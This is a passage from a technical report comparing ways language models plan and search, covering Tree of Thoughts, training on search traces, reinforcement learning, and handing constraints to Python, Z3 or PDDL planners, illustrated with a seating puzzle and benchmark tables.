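The Game of 24 search carries its alternatives forward together, so it never backtracks in the strict sense. For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a search that fills in one word at a time and goes back when GPT-4 judges that no word can fit one of the remaining clues. It got 60% of the words right, against 15.6% for chain of thought. Without backtracking it got 20%, but that version was also limited to 20 steps, compared with 100 for the full search. Bad judgements could also end a search too early. For example, GPT-4 took the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda". A search that ignored such judgements found the solutions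 to three puzzles that the normal search had missed.

### Looking ahead in a proof

*Explicit Planning Helps Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates the choice of a step from its execution more cleanly. A selection model picks premises, such as "Sally is a tumpus" and "Each tumpus is hot", and a deduction model combines them into "Sally is hot". To plan, the system continues a few steps ahead from each candidate step, and a verification model scores the candidate by how well the resulting statements prove the goal.

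They tested GPT-3.5 on PrOntoQA, where an earlier model's main problem had been misleading steps. On five-step proofs, the full system got 73% right and chain of thought got 66%, but with 100 problems that difference could be due to chance. An older method that also alternates selection and deduction, but doesn't look ahead, got 53%. This 20-point gap is better evidence that planning helps, because both methods divide the work in the same way.

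Zhao and colleagues let GPT-3.5 propose only one deduction per selection of premises in this test, because deductions were "almost always correct as long as the selection is correct". If so, nearly all the errors came from choosing the wrong premises. But they give no figure for this, and elsewhere they say that GPT-3.5 tends to invent incorrect deductions on the longer proofs.

Looking ahead made the system slower and more likely to accept false proofs. In a version with small models, each problem took 31 seconds on average instead of 2.8. When a goal had no proof, the search favored whatever the verification model would mistake for one, so the system got many more of these cases wrong than it had without planning. Any search that relies on an imperfect verifier has this problem. Zhao and colleagues fixed it in their system by training the verification model on such false proofs.

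### The order of the training examples

Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, asked whether a model can learn a good order of steps from examples. They trained small transformers, with 42 million parameters, on 1.8 million solved Sudokus. Each solution was a list of cells, with a row, a column and a value for each. The researchers varied only the order of the list:

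| Order of cells in training | Cells correct | Puzzles fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Top left to bottom right | 58.6% | 7.2% |
| Order in which a solver filled them | 94.2% | 87.2% |

All three models write equally long answers, so extra text or checking can't explain the 80-point gap. A model that has to fill the top-left cell first may need to do a long series of eliminations without writing any of them down. The solver fills a cell only once its strategies have determined the value, so a good plan also makes execution easier.

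Shah and colleagues then supplied the plan by having the solver name the next cell at each step, so the model only had to give its value. These hints eliminated more than four fifths of the errors made by the model trained on the solver's order, which now got 99.0% of the cells right. It could work out nearly every value, so its main weakness was finding a cell that was ready to fill. The same hints added only about three percentage points for the model trained on random orders. That model hadn't learned to deduce the values either, so the order of the training examples affected both skills.

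Keeping several partial solutions helped here too. With five kept, the model solved 94.2% of the puzzles, though this takes several times the computation.

The result partly addresses the concern, raised in the theory section, that solutions without dead ends can't teach a model where to begin. The solver's lists contain no dead ends or explanations, yet the model learned to pick a suitable next cell most of the time. But Shah and colleagues had removed every Sudoku that their solver couldn't finish with seven standard strategies and no guessing. They acknowledge that in the remaining puzzles any cell filled is progress, unlike in problems that require backtracking. The same is true of the logic grids they tested, and a model trained on the solver's order solved 91.2% of them. The models learned to order deductions, as in starting with Cleo in the seating puzzle, but didn't need to retract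 an assumption.

### Training on searches that include mistakes

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, trained a model to retract its steps. Their game, Countdown, is like the Game of 24 with a different target each time. They wrote out the complete searches of simple programs, with every failed attempt and every return to an earlier point. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short example in the same format, with the target 10 and the numbers 2, 3 and 5. In plain words it goes:

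> 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 3 and 10. These make 13 or 7, so go back. 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves 5 and 6. These make 11 or 1, so go back. 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5. 5 + 5 = 10, which reaches the goal.

The clean solution consists of the last two sums. Gandhi and colleagues trained one model of 250 million parameters on 500,000 clean solutions and another on 500,000 searches for the same problems, only 57% of which succeeded. The model trained on searches had seen far fewer correct solutions, but it solved 51.3% of new problems with four numbers, while the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.7%.

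Both models were trained for the same number of steps, but the search model writes longer answers. One printed search tries about 30 operations before it finds a three-operation solution. The search model can therefore fail many times within a single answer, while the clean-solution model gets one attempt. A fairer test would have given the clean-solution model as many attempts as fit in the length of a search.

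The searches also averaged about two arithmetic errors each. A wrong sum usually spoils one branch, and the model can still succeed on another. Search therefore protects against some execution errors as well as planning errors, so we can't attribute the whole 25-point gain to better planning.

Gandhi and colleagues then improved the model by having it attempt training problems and training it on the searches that succeeded. After three rounds, the share of new problems it solved rose by about 5 percentage points. Another method, a form of reinforcement learning that also rewarded short searches, raised it by about 6 points. The improved models could solve roughly 4% of a set of hard problems that none of the 12 original search programs had solved, so they weren't only copying those programs.

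### When training on search fails

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) report a less encouraging result in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They trained very small transformers to find the next node on a path through a network of one-way connections. They could generate practically unlimited examples, so a shortage of data couldn't explain any failure.

The choice of training examples mattered greatly. Random networks rarely require looking more than a step or two ahead, and models trained on them did badly when the goal was further away. Saparov and colleagues therefore built training examples from networks in which the required lookahead varied evenly and shortcuts didn't work. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on networks of up to 41 nodes.

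They also worked out how the trained models search. The model stores the set of nodes reachable from each node, for all nodes in parallel, and each layer merges these sets. If node 3 is reachable from node 1 and node 5 from node 3, the next layer can record that node 5 is reachable from node 1. The distance covered can double with each layer, so a few layers can search quite far without any written steps.

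But as the networks grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger models didn't learn the task more reliably. Saparov and colleagues then trained models on written searches with backtracking, much as Gandhi and colleagues had done. The models learned this more easily, and three layers were enough, but they still struggled on larger networks. Bigger models needed fewer examples but more computation overall.

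The two findings are compatible. Gandhi and colleagues showed that written searches work better than clean solutions at one size of problem, and Saparov and colleagues showed that the difficulty returns as problems grow. Their stronger conclusion, that standard training won't give future transformers the ability to search, is based on models thousands of times smaller than today's, and they allow that much larger ones might behave differently. Reasoning models have since found paths in much larger networks, though they fail at greater lookaheads. But those models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their results don't show what standard training alone can do.

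### How reasoning models came to backtrack

A reasoning model can learn to search without written examples to imitate. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026) summarise the usual training method in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*. The model writes several solutions to a question whose answer a program can check, and training makes the solutions that reached the right answer more probable.

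Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the seating puzzle. Six start with Ana in seat 1 and give an answer even though it can't satisfy the constraints. Two reach the contradiction, write "wait, that can't be right", and try seat 2. If only those two give the correct order, training makes everything in them more likely, including the decision to go back. After many problems, the model backtracks more often where backtracking tends to lead to right answers. The reward depends only on the answer, so it would equally favour a model that chose well the first time or made fewer slips.

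Reinforcement learning can strengthen backtracking only if the model already backtracks occasionally. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) stress in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning starts from models trained on vast numbers of human solutions.

### Does execution improve before planning?

Wang and colleagues also claim that a model first learns to do calculations and other routine steps reliably, because one slip can ruin a solution. After that, they say, most further gains come from better planning. Two 2026 surveys, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* and *From Reasoning to Agentic*, repeat this claim as a finding.

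The evidence depends on classifying the model's words as planning or execution. Wang and colleagues collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that occur in the most solutions. Words in these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", count as planning, and all other words count as execution.

During training, the model quickly became more certain of its execution words. The variety of its planning phrases increased over a longer period, along with accuracy and solution length. The researchers report this pattern across eight models, although the early phase was short or missing in the stronger ones.

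These measurements are a poor match for planning as this report defines it. In the Game of 24, the decision to start with 13 − 9 is the central part of the plan, but the method would count those symbols as execution. "Let's try a different approach" counts as planning whether the new approach is good or useless. Greater certainty about a calculation doesn't mean the calculation is right. The variety of phrases might also increase just because the solutions get longer.

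Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence with an experiment that put more weight on the planning phrases during training. They report that this clearly beat the standard method, which weights all words equally. So these phrases matter for learning, perhaps because they occur where a solution can change direction. But the result doesn't show that execution had stopped limiting performance.

Other evidence for the proposed order is mixed. Saparov and He found that errors shifted from invalid steps in smaller versions of GPT-3 to misleading steps in the largest, which fits the order. But Sinha and colleagues found large differences in execution between strong reasoning models on their running-sum task, so not all of these models master execution early. A direct test would run PrOntoQA's checker on copies of a model saved at different points in training and count the invalid and misleading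 steps in each.

### Training on constraint problems

Checking the final answer to a math or coding problem is easy but doesn't show which step went wrong. Astorga and colleagues train models on optimization problems such as routing and scheduling, where a program can check whether each step is allowed and how good the finished solution is. They can make a problem harder, for example by adding customers to a delivery route, and these checks still take little compute.

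For smaller problems, a solver scores each proposed step by the best complete solution still reachable after it. If a driver's best complete route is 40 km when customer A is next and 55 km when customer B is next, training favours A. Both steps are legal, so the difference in reward comes entirely from the choice between them, which is about as close as training gets to rewarding planning alone.

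When a solver would be too slow, the model does the search itself. A program removes illegal steps and merges equivalent steps that are worded differently. The model then learns from the best complete solution found. Astorga and colleagues report that training on these tasks improves step-by-step reasoning about optimization.

They also prove a limit on what any method can achieve with a given amount of search:

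> P(success) ≤ (I + log 2) / log N

N is roughly the number of solutions that could be the best one, and I is the information the search has gathered about which one is best. With about a million possibilities (2²⁰), a 50% chance of success requires at least 9 bits of information, or nine perfectly informative yes-or-no answers. With 2⁴⁰ possibilities, it requires at least 19. A model can get this information by searching for longer or by learning more from each step it tries. Only learning more from each step is better planning, and a score alone doesn't show which of these the model did.

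## Python programs compared with constraints handed to a solver

Instead of searching in text, a language model that can write code can write a program that searches, or it can list the constraints and leave the search to a solver. SatLM's large lead over Python came from a comparison with programs that mostly lay out their steps in order, so it is weak evidence about Python programs that search.

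### Three programs for one puzzle

In the seating puzzle, Ana sits next to Ben, Dev sits somewhere to the left of Ben, and Cleo sits next to neither Ana nor Dev. One way to program it is as a fixed sequence of steps:

```python
ana = 1                        # start at the left end
ben = ana + 1                  # next to Ana
cleo = 4                       # well away from Ana
dev = 10 - ana - ben - cleo    # the seat left over
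print(ana, ben, cleo, dev)
```

Python prints `1 2 4 3`, which puts Dev to the right of Ben and next to Cleo. The arithmetic is correct, but putting Ana in seat 1 and never revisiting that choice is a planning error. A fixed sequence can also give the right answer, for example by starting with `cleo = 4` and working leftwards through Ben, Ana and Dev. But a model can write that version only after it has worked out where Cleo sits, which leaves only subtraction for the program.

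A search program tries candidates until one meets the conditions:

```python
from itertools import permutations
for ana, ben, cleo, dev in permutations([1, 2, 3, 4]):
    if (abs(ana - ben) == 1 and dev < ben
            and abs(cleo - ana) > 1 and abs(cleo - dev) > 1):
        print(ana, ben, cleo, dev)
```

This prints the right answer, `2 3 4 1`, and the model doesn't need to know whom to place first. But it still has to design the search, and it can do that badly. Suppose its program gives each person the first free seat that breaks no rule so far, and never changes an earlier choice. Ana gets seat 1, Ben 2 and Cleo 3, and no seat is left that suits Dev. Trying every order avoids this, but 12 people can sit in 479,001,600 orders. A search that would take a week to find the answer is also a planning error if the user can only wait a minute.

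The third option is to list the constraints for Z3, which has a Python library:

```python
from z3 import *
people = Ints("ana ben cleo dev")
ana, ben, cleo, dev = people

def apart(p, q):
    return Or(p - q > 1, q - p > 1)

s = Solver()
s.add([And(1 <= p, p <= 4) for p in people])
s.add(Distinct(people))
s.add(Not(apart(ana, ben)))
s.add(dev < ben)
s.add(apart(cleo, ana), apart(cleo, dev))
s.check()
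print(s.model())
```

Z3 determines whom to place first and what to do at a dead end. The model therefore has little opportunity to make planning errors, unless it adds a guess of its own, such as `s.add(ana == 1)`, which would leave the puzzle without a solution.

Parsing errors are just as harmful in the constraint list as in the search program. If the model reverses Dev's condition and writes `dev > ben`, both programs return the correct order reversed, with Cleo in seat 1 and Dev in seat 4, and give no warning. If the model omits the condition, two orders fit. The search program prints both, but the Z3 program prints only one because it requests only one solution. To detect the ambiguity, it would have to exclude the first solution and run the solver again.

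### One program for every instance of a puzzle

*PuzzleBench* (Mittal, Kartik and colleagues, 2024; benchmark later renamed FCoReBench) compared Python with Z3 on 31 kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, graph colouring and packing a knapsack. At least 24 of the 31 are NP-hard. The researchers hid the puzzles' names and reworded the rules so that models couldn't easily recall a known solution. Most test puzzles were larger than the solved examples in the prompt.

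These are GPT-4-Turbo's average accuracies in percent. Random guessing would score 17.9.

| Method | What the model writes | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | a solution for each instance | 30.5 | not run |
| Logic-LM | constraints for each instance | 37.3 | 39.9 |
| PAL | one Python program per kind of puzzle | 48.5 | 66.5 |
| Puzzle-LM | one Python program per kind of puzzle, which produces constraints for Z3 | 60.5 | 93.6 |

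To give PAL and Puzzle-LM feedback, the researchers ran each program on solved examples, showed the model what had gone wrong, and let it rewrite the program up to four times. They did this five times from scratch and kept the best program. Logic-LM got help only with invalid syntax.

The fairest comparison is between PAL and Puzzle-LM. In both, the model reads the rules, writes one program that must work for every instance, and gets the same kind of feedback. But PAL's program has to do the search itself, while Puzzle-LM's leaves the search to Z3. Puzzle-LM scored 12 points higher without feedback and 27 points higher with it. Mittal and colleagues report that the PAL programs tended to try every combination and were often wrong or extremely slow. These are mostly planning errors, and they occurred even though the model was free to write any kind of search.

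Planning may not explain all 27 points. Mittal and colleagues suggest that declarative programs are easier to correct than imperative ones, so the feedback may also have removed more parsing errors from the Z3 programs.

Logic-LM also uses Z3 but did worse than PAL. It has no program to generate the constraints, so the model must write them all out for every instance, and larger puzzles need more of them. Even with feedback, 38% of its final answers were wrong, 6% of its attempts had invalid syntax, and in another 13% the model made a mistake converting Z3's solution to the required format. Whether a solver beats Python therefore depends on how much the model has to write for each instance.

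Puzzle-LM solved eight kinds of puzzle perfectly at the first attempt, mostly because each rule translates directly into a line of code. It solved another 17 perfectly after feedback. In one of these, the task is to find k points in a network that are all connected to one another. The model had added a rule that every neighbour of a chosen point must also be chosen, and a solved example exposed this parsing error.

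Feedback didn't fully fix the other six. In one, the task is to find a path that visits every point of a network once, and the model failed to express the existence of a path as constraints. This error is hard to classify because the model may have interpreted the condition correctly but failed to find a formula for it. Finding one takes some ingenuity, and Mittal and colleagues think average computer science students might struggle with it too.

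Someone with a single new puzzle has no solved examples to test a program on, so the figures without feedback are the better guide for them.

### When people supply the search

PAL's weakness was designing the search, which people can do in advance. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) have the model write only two functions, one that lists the positions reachable in a single move and one that tests whether a position is the goal. An ordinary search algorithm calls them.

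Checker Jumping shows how little this can require. The reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* collapsed at about four checkers of each colour. For that size, the two functions could be:

```python
rules = [("R_", "_R"), ("_B", "B_"), ("RB_", "_BR"), ("_RB", "BR_")]

def next_rows(row):            # the start is "RRRR_BBBB"
    return [row.replace(old, new) for old, new in rules if old in row]

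def is_goal(row):
    return row == "BBBB_RRRR"
```

The four rules let a red checker slide right, a blue one slide left, and each jump over one checker of the other colour. The row has only 630 possible arrangements. A breadth-first search, which examines every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on, finds the 24-move solution almost instantly.

Katz and colleagues stress that most methods of planning with language models are neither sound nor complete, so they may return invalid solutions or miss ones that exist. A suitable search algorithm is both sound and complete if the model's functions describe the puzzle correctly. The model doesn't write the plan, but it can still misstate the rules. If it omits the jumps, the search ends without a solution. If it lets checkers jump over their own colour, the search may return an illegal solution.

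Katz and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on four search problems, with a person helping the model correct its functions. In a follow-up, *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues (2025) replaced the person with automatic tests and again reached 100%, using models of various sizes. Once the functions work, the search needs no calls to the model, whereas Tree of Thoughts has to call GPT-4 at every step. But some of the tests were specific to the puzzle, and someone has to write those.

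### Tools for the puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

The same approach would work for most of the other puzzles in that paper. Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks has 531,441 positions, which a computer can search in seconds. River Crossing has at most 2,048 positions with five pairs and at most 8,192 with six, so a search would quickly have shown that a three-person boat can't get six pairs across. Blocks World with 30 blocks has more than 10³² arrangements, far too many to search blindly, but a program can still solve it by putting every block on the table and rebuilding the stacks, though this takes some extra moves.

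Shojaee and colleagues took the early failures on River Crossing as a sign that reasoning models may have trouble checking and satisfying constraints while they plan. A search program does both. Their experiments measure what a model can do without such a program, so they don't conflict with Lawsen's finding that models could write a working Lua function for Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to describe the puzzle in PDDL, a declarative language that defines each action by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. A conventional planning program then searches for the sequence of actions. If something goes wrong, the language model revises the description, up to four times.

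With this system, GPT-5-mini solved 91% of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles, compared with 73% when it wrote the moves itself. Since models know the plan for this puzzle, most of the gain probably comes from avoiding execution errors. On Blocks World, the planner made a difference only for the longest solutions (10 to 12 actions), where it added 7 points.

Using a planner had mixed results on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On boards with a very long corridor, it raised GPT-5-mini's score from about 13% to 34% and GPT-5's from 34% to 40%. But Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 76% to 68%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. A planner has little to search in a corridor, so the Gemini models' PDDL descriptions were probably wrong more often than their own plans.

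Some tools do a much smaller job. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba and recurrent networks to use a command that lists every place where a name occurs in the prompt. The trained models could then solve problems on graphs with 1,000 nodes, larger than any they had seen in training. The command does the kind of lookup that DeepSeek-R1 often got wrong in long, shuffled lists of connections, but the model still chooses the steps.

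### Direct answers, Python and Z3 on scheduling problems

Most of the evidence for solvers comes from models that were poor at solving such problems themselves. In *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with six models, four of them reasoning models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They took 100 problems from each of four benchmarks: finding a time for a meeting, planning a trip by direct flights, meeting as many friends as possible across San Francisco in a day, and the ZebraLogic grids. Each model attempted the problems in three ways: answering directly, writing any kind of Python program, and writing a program for Z3. When a program crashed or found no solution, the model could revise it up to five times.

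Writing a program did worse than answering directly in 15 of the 24 model-benchmark pairs according to the abstract, or 16 according to the counts in the text (12 for reasoning models and 4 for the others). Python beat Z3 in 15 of the 24. Neither count is strong evidence of a general difference, because a fair coin lands heads at least 15 times in 24 tosses about 15% of the time. But they are hard to reconcile with SatLM's large, consistent lead over both rivals on problems with systems of equations.

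One reason is that reasoning models can now do much of the planning themselves. Another is that these problems often need only a simple search, such as a Python program that tries every half-hour slot for a meeting. Models are also much better at writing Python than at using Z3's library, where wrong calls were the main cause of crashes.

Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues examined 80 programs by Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 by hand and classified the errors in those that ran. A program could leave out a constraint, state one wrongly, or set up or call the solver wrongly. In a Python program, the "solver" is whatever search the model wrote, so the last category covers planning errors. Most errors were wrongly stated constraints, and for Qwen3 the share was 95%. For example, one program treated a start time of 2:16 as an end time. Missing constraints were much less common, although the paper's conclusion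 mentions them first.

When the program or the solver does the search, parsing errors become the main cause of failure. This also explains why programs didn't perform better on larger problems. The model has to write down more constraints correctly, even though searching is no harder for it. In 10 of 12 pairings, the Python programs solved less than half as many of the problems with the most constraints as of those with the fewest.

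The trip problems show how a misreading can make a problem look impossible. In one, a traveller has 7 days to spend 4 in Madrid, 3 in Dublin and 2 in Tallinn. That adds up to 9, so the trip fits only if each of the two travel days counts towards both cities. A program that counts each travel day once finds no solution, and running the search again can't help. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 consistently did better on trips when they answered directly than when they wrote programs, but programs worked better for the problems about meeting friends.

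### Models that solve the problem before writing the program

A reasoning model may solve the problem in the long text it writes before its program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examines how often this happens in 2,000 outputs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The prompts for Python and Z3 told the models to let the program solve the problem. Another language model labelled each paragraph of reasoning, and its labels matched a human reader's on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

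The reasoning included some solving, such as trying out a value or ruling one out, in 85% of the outputs, and it reached a complete answer in 77%. Solving took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. On the meeting-friends task, it grew from about 3,900 tokens per output for the smallest third of problems to 11,000 for the largest third.

Most programs then worked out the answer again from scratch. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9%, took something from the answer in the reasoning. The seating puzzle can illustrate each way of doing this:

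| Taken from the reasoning | In the seating puzzle | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | `print(2, 3, 4, 1)` | 47 |
| Part of the answer | `cleo = 4`, then a loop over the other seats | 88 |
| The order of the search | a loop that reaches the expected answer first | 28 |
| Nothing | the loop over all 24 orders | 1,628 |

A one-line program that prints an answer is a chain of thought with a `print` command at the end, even though it looks like program-aided prompting, because the model did both the planning and the execution. When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 programs that simply printed it was right, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently. When the answer in the reasoning was right, testing the output could not distinguish the two kinds of program.

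Models spent more of their reasoning on solving the problem when they wrote Python than when they wrote for Z3. The difference was largest on the meeting-friends problem, at 20 percentage points. A Python program for that problem must choose an order in which to visit people, whereas Z3 finds one itself. The differences were only 6 points on calendar scheduling and 3 on ZebraLogic. Blocks World showed a 16-point difference between Python and PDDL, but the PDDL prompt also included a partial description of the puzzle, which may account for some of the difference. The pattern fits the idea that Python leaves planning to the model, which then does some of it before writing the code.

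This extra solving was mostly wasted. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues compared outputs for the same problem and found no link between the amount of solving and the chance that the program was right. Warning the models against solving reduced it by only about a quarter. Replacing the names, times and places with placeholders reduced the tokens spent on solving by 97%. For example, the model might read that Person2 has a meeting from T3 to T2, and its program would look up the actual times when it ran. Accuracy rose slightly with placeholders, by an amount that could be chance.

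Placeholders also guarantee that the program computes the answer, because the model lacks the information to print it directly. So far, they have been useful only for calendar scheduling and meeting friends, with two models. The conditions in the seating puzzle contain almost nothing that placeholders could hide.

### Added constraints and the choice of language

Solvers differ in what they can express easily. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* by adding one sentence to standard planning problems, such as "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after" in Blocks World.

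They had models plan directly or describe the problem in one of several languages. PDDL3 is an extension of PDDL with its own notation for constraints. These are the percentages of 100 Blocks World problems solved, before and after the added sentence, when the model could revise a description that produced an error:

| Method | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
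| Direct plan | 98 → 59 | 91 → 54 | 92 → 48 |
| PDDL | 97 → 60 | 79 → 46 | 69 → 42 |
| PDDL3 | 99 → 62 | 63 → 33 | 76 → 45 |
| Z3 | 53 → 31 | 28 → 13 | 36 → 18 |

Z3 did badly even without the extra sentence. It has no built-in way to represent actions, so the program must define the state of the blocks at every step, how each action changes it, and what stays the same. PDDL handles most of that automatically. Declarative prompting therefore includes different methods, and a solver that works well for seating puzzles may work poorly for sequences of moves.

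The added sentence lowered the score of nearly every method by a third or more. For PDDL, the loss must come mostly from errors in the descriptions, because the planner does the search. Some constraints are awkward to express in PDDL. To forbid stacking block 1 on block 2, one correct solution adds a new property for forbidden pairs, lists the pair in the starting state, and makes the stacking action check it. A model that omits any of these three changes makes a parsing error, even if it interpreted the sentence correctly.

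With revision, Gemini's score on the constrained problems rose from 60 to 76 when it first described the problem without the extra sentence and then edited the description to include it. It scored 59 when it planned directly. The planner was the same, so the whole gain came from a better description. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 46 to 56, which only brought it level with its direct plans.

Solvers also lost some of their usual advantages once a constraint was present. On puzzles with meaningless names, the accuracy of direct planning fell sharply, while that of PDDL descriptions held up. But adding a sentence that stated a constraint cut the accuracy of those descriptions by at least two thirds.

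### Planning with and without a planner

For recent models, the benefit of a planner depends heavily on the model. La Malfa and colleagues ran their PDDL system on PlanBench and on Natural Plan, the source of the calendar, meeting and trip problems above. These are the success rates in percent:

| Task | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, planner | Gemini 3 Flash, direct | Gemini 3 Flash, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
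| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocks World, names disguised | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics, names disguised | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Calendar | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting friends | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Trips | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

On the four PlanBench tasks at the top, GPT-5.4 described the puzzles almost perfectly but solved few of them by itself. These failures were therefore mostly planning or execution errors. The planner removes both kinds, so the proportion of each is unknown. Gemini 3 Flash made almost no such errors. It isn't clear why the two models differ so much. GPT-5.4 led the tests in *PlanningBench* at its highest reasoning setting, so it may have used much less reasoning here.

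Small differences in the table mean little because GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and its judgments were not consistent. When it judged GPT-5.4's answers three times, the success rate for a single task varied by up to 12 points.

The trip problems are an exception. GPT-5.4 failed nearly all of them and Gemini solved nearly all of them, with or without a planner. La Malfa and colleagues looked into the low scores and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted a travel day only towards the city of departure, whereas the benchmark counts it towards both cities. If GPT-5.4 did the same, its 5% score comes from one parsing error repeated on almost every problem. The researchers point out that the benchmark's reading is debatable, but no planner could have corrected the difference.

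### What a solver can guarantee

If a model like Gemini 3 Flash plans as well alone as with a planner, accuracy is no longer much of a reason to use the planner. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives another reason, which is that users can't tell from a high average whether a particular answer is right. It recommends combining neural networks with exact checkers or solvers wherever the constraints are strict and can be stated, checking takes few resources, and violations have serious consequences.

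In their design, a neural network proposes an answer and a checker tests it against every constraint. If the answer fails, the network gets a description of the fault and tries again. After a set number of attempts, a solver takes over. Every answer that reaches the user has passed the checker or come from the solver, so it satisfies the constraints even if the network is unreliable. The design can take little compute, because checking a Sudoku takes less than a millionth of a second and the solver runs only when the network fails.

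Kong and colleagues' evidence is mostly about networks built for puzzles such as Sudoku. One of these, SATNet, solved 98.3% of Sudokus like those in its training data but only 3.2% of Sudokus with fewer digits filled in. This drop is a good argument for checking the answers of that kind of network. It is weaker evidence about reasoning models, for which they mainly cite GPT-5's score of 33% on a set of especially hard Sudokus. Checking would be useful even without these figures, because a model that is right 99% of the time still doesn't indicate which of its answers are wrong.

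The guarantee covers only the constraints that the checker receives. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may translate a problem wrongly, and they note that it may also answer without calling the tool or override the tool's result. Their design prevents the last two errors by putting the checker outside the model's control, but it can't prevent a wrong translation. For example, a checker given the wrong condition `dev > ben` would approve the mirror image of the correct seating order and reject the correct one.

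The guarantee is therefore most useful when people write the constraints themselves, or when one program serves many instances and its users can test it first. A hospital could check a rostering program against old rosters and then use it every week. For a single problem stated in words, the user still has to trust the model's translation, but that translation is short enough to read. Comparing `dev < ben` with "Dev sits somewhere to the left of Ben" takes a few seconds, while finding an error in thousands of tokens of reasoning can take longer than solving the puzzle.
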